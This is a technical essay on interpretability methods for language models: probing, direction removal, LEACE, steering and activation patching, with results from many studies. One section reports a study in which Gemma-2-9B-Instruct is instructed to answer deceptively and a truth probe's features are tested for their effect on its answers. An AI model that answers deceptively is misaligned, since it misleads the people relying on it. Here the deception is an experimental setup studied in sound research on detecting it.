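A model's activations can separate two groups perfectly even if no later layer uses the direction that separates them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where x₁ is 1 if the text is a question and −1 if it isn't, and x₂ is 1 for French and −1 for English. The only later layer computes 3x₁ + 0x₂ and uses the result to choose between a question mark and a full stop. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) separates French from English perfectly, yet changing x₂ has no effect on the output. The probe's score would be the same if the later layer computed 3x₁ + 3x₂, which does depend on x₂.

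A transformer's residual stream can still contain a category that later layers don't use, because an earlier layer used it or because it was already in the word embeddings.

### Is readable information enough for representation?

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probe scores to indicate the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. The best argument for counting readable information as represented is that a later neuron could detect the category in one step, whether or not the current task requires doing so. For example, a model may not use a text's language to predict punctuation but may need that information to translate the text in the next prompt, and no finite set of tests covers every prompt.

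Others argue that representation also requires use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so on this account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

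The argument for the last two conditions is that information alone is too common. Almost everything correlates with something else, and mutual information is symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. Probes also succeed on networks with random weights, whose later layers have not been trained to use any of the information. Defenders of the readability view can answer this by requiring a score well above the random-weight baseline, but a trained network's later layers may also not use the category, as in the punctuation example.

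Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so an unused state could still count as a representation. The disagreement is mainly about what "representation" should mean, and on either view, showing that the model's output depends on the category requires a separate test.

### Properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their training task doesn't require. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training examples. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varies. For comparison,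 they trained the same kind of network on a random sample of the original data of the same size.

They then probed both networks for tense on sentences in the past and the present. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where chance is 50%. They repeated the experiment for two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. Across all three properties and four network types, removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points.

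Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch also encoded properties they did not need. In experiments with synthetic data, networks encoded a property even when it varied randomly with respect to the task.

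The probes were small nonlinear networks, so the scores don't measure linear separability. The experiment shows that a probe can decode a property even when the task doesn't require it, but not that the networks ignored tense. A network trained only on past-tense sentences could still respond differently to a present-tense one.

### A change that a probe could locate and the model could not report

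In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with a model's own answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public training checkpoints, nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of every word in one of them. They asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a logistic regression probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the last token, 24 layers after the layer where they added the vector.

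The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe located the altered sentence in 98.3% of held-out trials, while the model did so in 11.1%, which is chance for nine sentences. In the released base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%. Before the model had been trained, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

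The early checkpoint therefore contained information that could answer the question, but this information did not affect its answers enough to raise their accuracy above chance. The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials in each fold, while the model saw no examples. The model may also have been too early in training to follow the question.

The later success doesn't show that the model uses the same features as the probe. The gap also depends on the layer where the vector is added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model answered correctly in only 37.7% of trials.

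### How to remove a direction

Researchers can test for dependence by removing what the probe reads and letting the model continue:

1. Fit a linear classifier and divide its weights by their length, which gives a direction d of length 1.
2. Replace each activation x by x − (x·d)d, so that its coordinate along d becomes zero.
3. Fit a new classifier to the edited activations. If it does better on held-out examples than always choosing the larger group, remove its direction too, and repeat.
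4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the effects.

The first three steps are iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced. Step 3 fits a new classifier because the original one cannot separate the groups once its direction has been removed from the activations: it gives every example the same score, b. A classifier kept from before the edit is called a frozen probe, and one fitted to the edited activations is called a retrained probe. Only the retrained probe tests whether another hyperplane still separates the groups.

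The earlier example with correlated noise shows why one projection may not be enough. The best classifier had weights (1, −0.9) and an accuracy of 87%. A classifier retrained after removing that direction still reaches 60% on the one remaining dimension. A second round would remove that dimension and leave nothing. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), takes only one step and leaves the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier can do better than chance on it.

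*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on gender in word embeddings. Removing the difference of means once made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of iterative projection did, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves a theorem that also involves equal means. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, including logistic loss and hinge loss, if and only if the groups have the same mean activation.

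If both groups have mean m, a linear predictor's average score is w·m + b in each group. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group's scores is at least the loss at their average, so always predicting w·m + b does at least as well as the linear predictor. If the means differ, a small weight vector along their difference lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant, because the slope of the loss in that direction isn't zero.

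The theorem covers expected loss, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC. Suppose one group has readings of 1, 1 and −2 and the other has three readings of 0. Both means are 0, but a threshold of ½ classifies five of the six correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. No linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly when their means are equal, but a nonlinear one may, as in the earlier example where only the squared coordinate indicates whether a text mentions a country.

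Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change among those that are linear apart from a constant shift. For two groups it reduces to

x′ = x − δ (w·(x − m)) / (w·δ), where w = Σₓ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference of means, m is the overall mean and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. The edit uses the discriminant weights to estimate the category, then subtracts that estimate along the difference of means. In the example with correlated noise, if m is zero and the groups are equal in size, it replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.9x₂, x₂). The first coordinate keeps the noise it shares with the second. The average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting x₁ to zero. If the researcher knows each example's label when making the edit, shifting each group's mean to m is enough, and the average squared change is 0.25.

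### What BERT's word predictions depend on

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined iterative projection with a test of behaviour. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's final representation of each word, just before the layer that uses it to predict the word. They used linear support vector classifiers and stopped when the last one's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label.

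The table gives their results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All columns except the second are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
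| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The model depended most clearly on the coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered word accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by 4. Probes also detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing the phrase boundary information slightly improved the model's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is too few to rule out a relationship.

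Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but their evidence is weak. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys most predictions, whichever dimensions are removed. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the researchers removed the chosen directions or random ones.

The result for phrase boundaries also changed when words were hidden. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal had a smaller effect in both cases. The drops are slight, but they don't support the view that BERT ignores phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word.

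A further control tests whether the procedure removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues attached a vector that stated the true label to each edited representation and retrained the prediction layer. When the words were visible to the model, accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information along with the relations. A good recovery is not conclusive, because the retrained layer may have learned a new way to predict words from the remaining information.

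### Language directions and a retrained probe

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) show how far frozen and retrained probes can differ. They gave four language models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and used the average activation for each language to find up to ten directions that distinguish the languages. They then removed these directions from activations on a second set of 250 problems. They kept all translations of a problem in the same part of the data, so no probe was tested on a problem it had trained on.

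Before the edit, probes identified the language perfectly. The table gives accuracy in percent for the frozen probe at one layer of each model after ten directions were removed, and for the least accurate retrained probe in the study. Chance is about 9%.

| Model | Frozen, language directions | Frozen, principal components | Frozen, random directions | Lowest retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
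| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 | 99.9 |

The retrained probes show that much of the language information in three models remained after the edit, although the frozen probes alone would suggest that most of it had been erased. Removing principal components chosen without language labels lowered the frozen probes' scores about as much, so the drop isn't specific to language.

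By the LEACE theorem, the languages' mean activations must still have differed after the edit. One reason may be that Punglia and colleagues found the directions on one set of problems and tested the probes on another.

In this test they did not pass the edited activations on to later layers. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, they weakened ten language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the last layers. The most accurate version raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The directions therefore affect behaviour even though they don't contain all the information about language.

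### A removal that worsened the behaviour

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested a direction that seemed likely to cause an error. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Early in training, Pythia-160M, a small language model, usually assigns the higher probability to the repeated name. At one checkpoint it was correct in 31.7% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing.

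At the second "John", a linear classifier could detect whether the name had already appeared. Subtracting the classifier's direction lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Accuracy should have risen if this information caused the error. Subtracting random directions, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, had little effect.

The model's output is therefore sensitive to the direction, but not in the way the hypothesis predicted. The larger drops are not evidence about missing information, because an edit erases what a direction encodes only if it leaves every activation with the same value along that direction, and subtracting four times as much doesn't do that. The single subtraction changed accuracy by only about 8 of 300 prompts, and Dahiya and Blondin fitted the direction on the same prompts. Replacing the whole activation at the second "John"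 with random numbers of the same overall size did reduce the preference for the repeated name, so something in that activation contributed to the error, but apparently not this direction.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a truth probe into smaller parts and removed them separately. They told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction t_G, which separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

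To break the probe's direction into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

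Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, a figure from the largest set reported in the main comparison, which had 54 shared features. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%. In five repetitions with 23 features in each set, the averages were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. When the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

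The shared features therefore matter more than the probe-only ones, though the difference is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The random baseline is weak because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A better control would choose random features that change the activation by the same amount. But the size of the edit doesn't explain the shared features' advantage. With 16 features in each set, removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length and changed 12.1% of answers, while removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% and changed 6.1%.

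Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model depends on it to some extent. Editing the shared features changed the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This did not make the model honest, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features contribute evidence for answering "True", so the model is more likely to answer "False" without them.

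Alignment with the probe doesn't reflect how active a feature is. When they chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, the set changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe's weights therefore helped find features that affect the answer, but only in combination with the activations.

### Copies, damage and compensation

A model that depends on a category can still give the same output after one copy of the category is removed, if it has another copy. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the next layer chooses A when x₁ + x₂ is greater than ½. Setting either coordinate to zero doesn't change the answer, but setting both to zero changes it for every member of A. Fitting a classifier to both coordinates would give the direction (1, 1), and projecting out that direction would remove both copies. It would not remove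 a copy at another token position, which attention may retrieve later. Linear removal can also leave a nonlinear copy at the same position.

A change in output can instead come from damage to something else. If the fitted direction encodes a confound such as format, removing it could change the answers. Even with perfect labels, projecting out a direction weakens every other feature that isn't at right angles to it. It can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. If the average coordinate along d is 50, setting the coordinate to 50 for every input removes the same information as setting it to zero, but disrupts the activations much less. Random directions are a useful control, but activations usually vary less along them than along a direction found by a probe. A stricter control would remove a direction that is unrelated to the category but whose removal changes the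 activations by the same amount.

Later layers may also compensate for an edit. Suppose a later layer adds nothing to x₁ when x₁ is already 1, but recomputes the category from earlier tokens when x₁ is 0. Removing the category from x₁ then has no effect on the output, even though the model would have used the category in x₁ without the edit. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by editing BERT's final representation, which leaves no later attention layer to recompute the property. But an edit there can't reveal whether the model used the property in earlier layers. They suggest this may be why removing phrase boundaries had so little effect. After editing an earlier layer, researchers can fit new probes to the layers that follow to check whether the category has returned.

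## Does moving activations along the separating direction change the output?

Moving an activation across the boundary between two groups tests whether the model uses the direction that separates them. If a model uses a direction that separates true statements from false ones, moving a false statement's activation far enough toward the true side should make the model call the statement true. This is a more specific prediction than removing the direction tests, since removal can change the output just by damaging other information. Researchers move activations either by steering, which adds a fixed vector, or by activation patching, which copies values from another run of the model.

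### Steering

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

while the model runs. Here v is a direction and α sets the strength. If a later neuron has weights r, its input changes by α(r·v), so the effect depends on the angle between v and r. How well v separates the groups doesn't enter the formula.

Adding any large enough vector can disturb a model, so researchers compare v with random vectors of the same length. This test is easy to pass because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with r. A direction with a cosine of 0.12 would affect the neuron ten times as much, even though it is 83 degrees away from r. A stricter control is the difference of means for an unrelated category or for shuffled labels, scaled to the same length.

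Researchers should also try several strengths, because an effect that grows with α and reverses when α is negative is better evidence than a change at a single value. At high strengths, the added vector αv leaves little of the original activation h. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each step, so if αv is ten times as long as h, h shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size. The model may then produce text that mentions the intended concept but makes no sense, so researchers need to score coherence separately.

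In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. For each of 50 random pairs of image classes, they added the difference between the classes' mean activations at every image token, at several strengths. A language model rated the answers for coherence and for how far they moved towards the target class, and human ratings correlated strongly with these scores. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. Vectors derived from the class names instead of images did no better than random ones.

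Steering had less effect in later layers, although linear probes identified the image's class well throughout the network. Setting all the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the answers. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the model has moved the image information into the text tokens by then. Coherence alone is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score highly. But the weaker effect of steering in later layers supports the same conclusion.

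### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on input A, saves an activation, and puts it in place of the corresponding activation in a run on input B. To patch only one direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces B's activation with

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The patch gives B's activation the same coordinate along v as A's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If h_A = (4, 1), h_B = (1, 3) and v = (1, 0), the patched activation is (4, 3). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching a single neuron is the case where v is that neuron's axis.

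Steering adds the same vector to every input, while the size of a patch depends on the pair of inputs. The patched coordinate always takes a value that occurred in a real run, though its combination with the other coordinates may never have occurred. Useful controls include patching from an input in the same category, which should have little effect, and patching along random directions. Patching the whole activation tests whether the output can respond to a change at that position.

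### Marks and Tegmark's study of truth

Marks and Tegmark used both methods and compared several probes by their effect as well as their accuracy. Eight of their datasets contained template statements about the locations of cities, translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers, including negated and compound versions. They adapted three less tidy datasets from earlier work. Another dataset, "likely", contained 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token.

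Marks and Tegmark chose where to steer using the patching experiment mentioned earlier. The prompt contained two labelled examples, followed by the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label as true or false. They replaced one residual stream activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured the change in the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE". Patching had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

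In LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, the first two principal components clearly separated true from false statements in the template sets. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, the first component computed from the city statements also separated true from false statements in other sets, including some less tidy ones.

Probes also transferred between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whether they were trained with difference of means, logistic regression or contrast-consistent search. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this. Probes trained on the "likely" set did worse than chance on some sets where the false statements tended to be more probable text, so the models must represent something about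 truth besides the probability of the text.

For the steering experiment, the prompt contained two labelled translations and then a new one to judge. The researchers added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

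If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises D for the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The same scale applies to the effect on true statements. The table gives results for the difference of means first, then for logistic regression.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
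|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Larger than | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Likely | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

For the probes trained on true and false statements, moving activations along the difference of means changed the output more than moving them along the logistic regression direction in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. The gap in effect was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark attribute it to logistic regression tilting its weights away from other features that overlap with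 truth.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the "likely" direction, which is the difference of means between probable and improbable text, made the model treat false statements as true almost as well as the cities direction did (0.70 against 0.77). Truth has a 0.95 correlation with the probability of the text in the translation set, so steering towards probable text and steering towards truth could give the same answers. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help to distinguish the two.

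### Comparing directions at equal strength

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true statements, so the added vectors have different lengths. If δ is the difference of means and a probe's weights are at an angle φ to it, the added vector has length ||δ|| cos φ. For the difference of means, φ is zero and the added vector is δ. For logistic regression weights at 60 degrees to δ, the added vector is half as long as δ and moves the activation only a quarter as far in the direction of δ.

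Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from the smaller steps. If the effect were proportional to movement along δ, an angle of 66 degrees would be enough to reduce 0.77 to 0.13. Steering with each direction at the same set of lengths would show how much of the gap remains.

Another comparison favoured a support vector classifier over averaging. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for directions for concepts such as "located in France". To make a model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" in every layer and added the one for Germany. They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table gives the percentages of correct classifications and successful edits.

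| Direction | Llama 2 7B, correct | Llama 2 7B, edited | GPT-J, correct | GPT-J, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 81 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Support vector | 73 | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Average activation | 70 | 55 | 73 | 56 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict Marks and Tegmark, because the edits again differed in length. Chanin and colleagues scaled every concept's direction to length 1 before subtracting one from another. Average activations for different countries are probably similar. If the cosine between two of them is 0.95, the difference between their scaled directions has a length of 0.32. For two support vector directions at right angles, the difference has a length of 1.41, so the same strength setting would produce an edit more than four times as large. The researchers report one setting per model.

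The relational directions performed best at both classification and editing. To find them, Chanin and colleagues approximated the model's computation from a subject such as "Paris" to an object such as "France" by a linear function, o = Ws + b, where s and o are the subject and object activations and W is an average of the model's derivatives. They then used an approximate inverse of W to convert the activation for "France" into a direction for subjects. The derivatives measure how later activations respond to the subject, and training a classifier doesn't use this information. This may be why the directions worked well for editing, though their higher classification accuracy shows that they also separated the groups better.

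### Steering towards step-by-step answers and tones of voice

Saglam and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations could replace an instruction to answer step by step. They compared prompts with and without the instruction, and added the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token position. They report that this reliably produced step-by-step answers, and suggest that a single vector can capture this kind of reasoning.

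The result shows that moving activations along the direction changes the model's output, which the perfect separation of the two kinds of prompt could not show. But the vector may only need to change the first few words, because a model that has written "Let's analyze each option" is likely to continue step by step without further steering. A suitable control would insert such an opening without steering. If the vector can replace the whole instruction, it should also change answer accuracy by as much as the instruction does.

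Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, steered four audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. The models had to tell questions from statements by intonation, or recognise emotions, in recordings where the words gave little or no clue. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and task, the correct category was readable from the late layers, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1. Yet in seven combinations the models relied less on the audio than on a written description of the speaker's tone.

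The researchers then edited the activation at the answer position, in the layer where the category was easiest to read. They either added a class-mean direction or copied in the activation from another recording. Every edit shifted the answers in the predicted direction. In most combinations, one edit was enough to push the model towards the category it had rarely chosen.

Peng and Nuchged describe this as a directional bias, because the edits did not selectively correct the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "question" when a score is above zero, and gives recordings of three questions scores of −1, −2 and −4 and recordings of three statements scores of −3, −5 and −6. It labels all six as statements. Steering that adds 3.5 to every score corrects two of the questions but makes the model mislabel one statement as a question. If the score is a linear function of the activation, adding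 a fixed vector has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it can't improve the ranking of the recordings.

A second study by Peng and Nuchged (2026), *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested such a change of threshold directly. They added a constant to the score of each possible answer to offset the model's general tendency to favor some answers over others. Accuracy improved for all five systems on both collections of emotional speech. A badly placed threshold therefore accounted for part of the models' failure to use information in the speech.

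### When an intervention has little effect

The same study found emotion information in the systems' activations, but this information seemed to have little influence on their answers. The systems named the correct emotion 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the activation at the answer position was 75.2% accurate. In the most extreme case, the model was 27.9% accurate and the probe 72.2%. The best linear rule based only on the scores for the four possible answers reached 35.4%, so changing the thresholds could not have closed most of the gap.

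To test whether the remaining information affected the answers, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. In an intermediate layer, they patched the receiver's activation h_r with the donor's activation h_d:

h_r + P(h_d − h_r)

P is the projection onto a set of four directions, and three such sets were tested. The first spanned the output weights for the four answers. The second came from an emotion classifier restricted to directions at right angles to those weights, and the third was random. A further test replaced the whole activation to check that the later layers could respond.

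The second set of directions carried emotion information that generalised to new speakers, but patching them usually had little more effect on the answers than patching random directions. This is good evidence that the selected directions had little influence at that layer and position. The models may still use emotion information in other directions or at other tokens, which the patch left unchanged.

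A null result is much weaker evidence if the researchers can't show that their intervention works. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate in its written reasoning, their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the model's final answer was 22.1% accurate, close to chance. They then steered activations at layer 20 with a vector 0.4 times as long as the activation, to raise the probe's score for a different candidate.

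Before interpreting their results, Han and colleagues steered the model at the position where it writes its final answer. This should have been the easiest place to change the answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases. Steering at earlier positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, which showed that the intervention was running. The vector may have been too weak, in the wrong layer or in a direction the model doesn't use. Han and colleagues declared the experiment uninterpretable under a rule they had set in advance. Without this check, an unchanged answer after steering in the middle of the reasoning could have been mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use the information there.

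In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues copied whole activations between positions in the same run. When they replaced the activation before a mention of one candidate with the one from before a mention of another, the model mentioned the second candidate in 70% of cases. Copying from a random position had this result in 8.6% of cases, and adding noise of the same size in 0.3%. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases after the swap, compared with 0.3% without it. They point out that the effect on the next mention is close to expected, since the activation just before a word must contain what the model needs to produce it. They didn't decide in advance how small an effect would count as negligible, so they don't conclude that the final answer is independent of these activations.

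### The subspace-patching illusion

A successful intervention has the opposite problem, because a direction can change a model's behaviour without being part of what normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden coordinates and an output that always equals x:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The first coordinate separates positive from negative inputs perfectly but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value for all inputs. Only the third carries x to the output.

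Suppose a researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1. The activation changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), so the output changes from −1 to 2 − 1 = 1. Patching the third coordinate would have changed the output by the same amount. The two runs differ in the first coordinate, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second coordinate. Patching either of these two coordinates alone leaves the output unchanged.

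Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Dahiya and Blondin. Earlier work had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They then tested the directions on sentences with new names and templates. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

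| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part of the direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 coordinates to 768, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions. The part of the optimised direction in those dimensions can't affect the output on its own, yet removing it cut the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. That part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did. Later layers can read every part of the residual stream, so there the researchers removed the part of the direction outside the 192 dimensions read by the three attention heads that matter most for this task. The direction kept most of its effect.

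The MLP result did not depend on what the layer had learned. After the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Patching along these directions stopped working when the researchers removed the part that the output matrix maps to zero.

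### The reply and the tests that distinguish the cases

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they say the examples advanced the field.

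The small network shows why the definition is open to dispute. The hidden activation's coordinate along v is x/√2, and the output's weight along v is √2, so v contributes exactly x to the output. The other two dimensions together contribute zero. In this description v carries the whole signal, just as the third coordinate does in the original one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this example, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges their roles. They argue that the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. If it were not real, many MLP layers would contain two representations of the same variable that cancel out, which they consider implausible.

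Researchers can use several tests to find what produces an effect, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. They can remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeat the patch. They can also patch the whole activation. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has none, as in GPT-2's MLP, the model doesn't normally produce that effect through that component. Researchers can also trace which earlier components write to the direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at a token position passes through it, so none can bypass the patch there.

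It also helps to choose subspaces without optimising for their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes choosing subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that combining their values from different inputs is less likely to create unusual activations.

Interventions on the residual stream can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the optimised direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. It also reports that, in unmodified models on natural tasks, learned patches can act through routes the model doesn't normally use, mostly through attention. It compares these patches with what *Addressing divergent representations* calls "pernicious" departures from normal activations, which activate hidden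 pathways, unlike harmless departures.

An automatic check for unusual activations is hard to design. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the activations' variances and correlations, to measure how far a patched activation is from the normal range. By default, it flags distances above 2. If the formula covers all the coordinates of a normally distributed activation, the typical distance is about the square root of their number, or 64 for 4,096 coordinates, so the check would flag even unedited activations. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, but a legitimate patch could also have an effect that large. A distance check can also miss patches that really are pernicious, because patching along one direction never moves an activation farther than the full difference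 between two natural activations.

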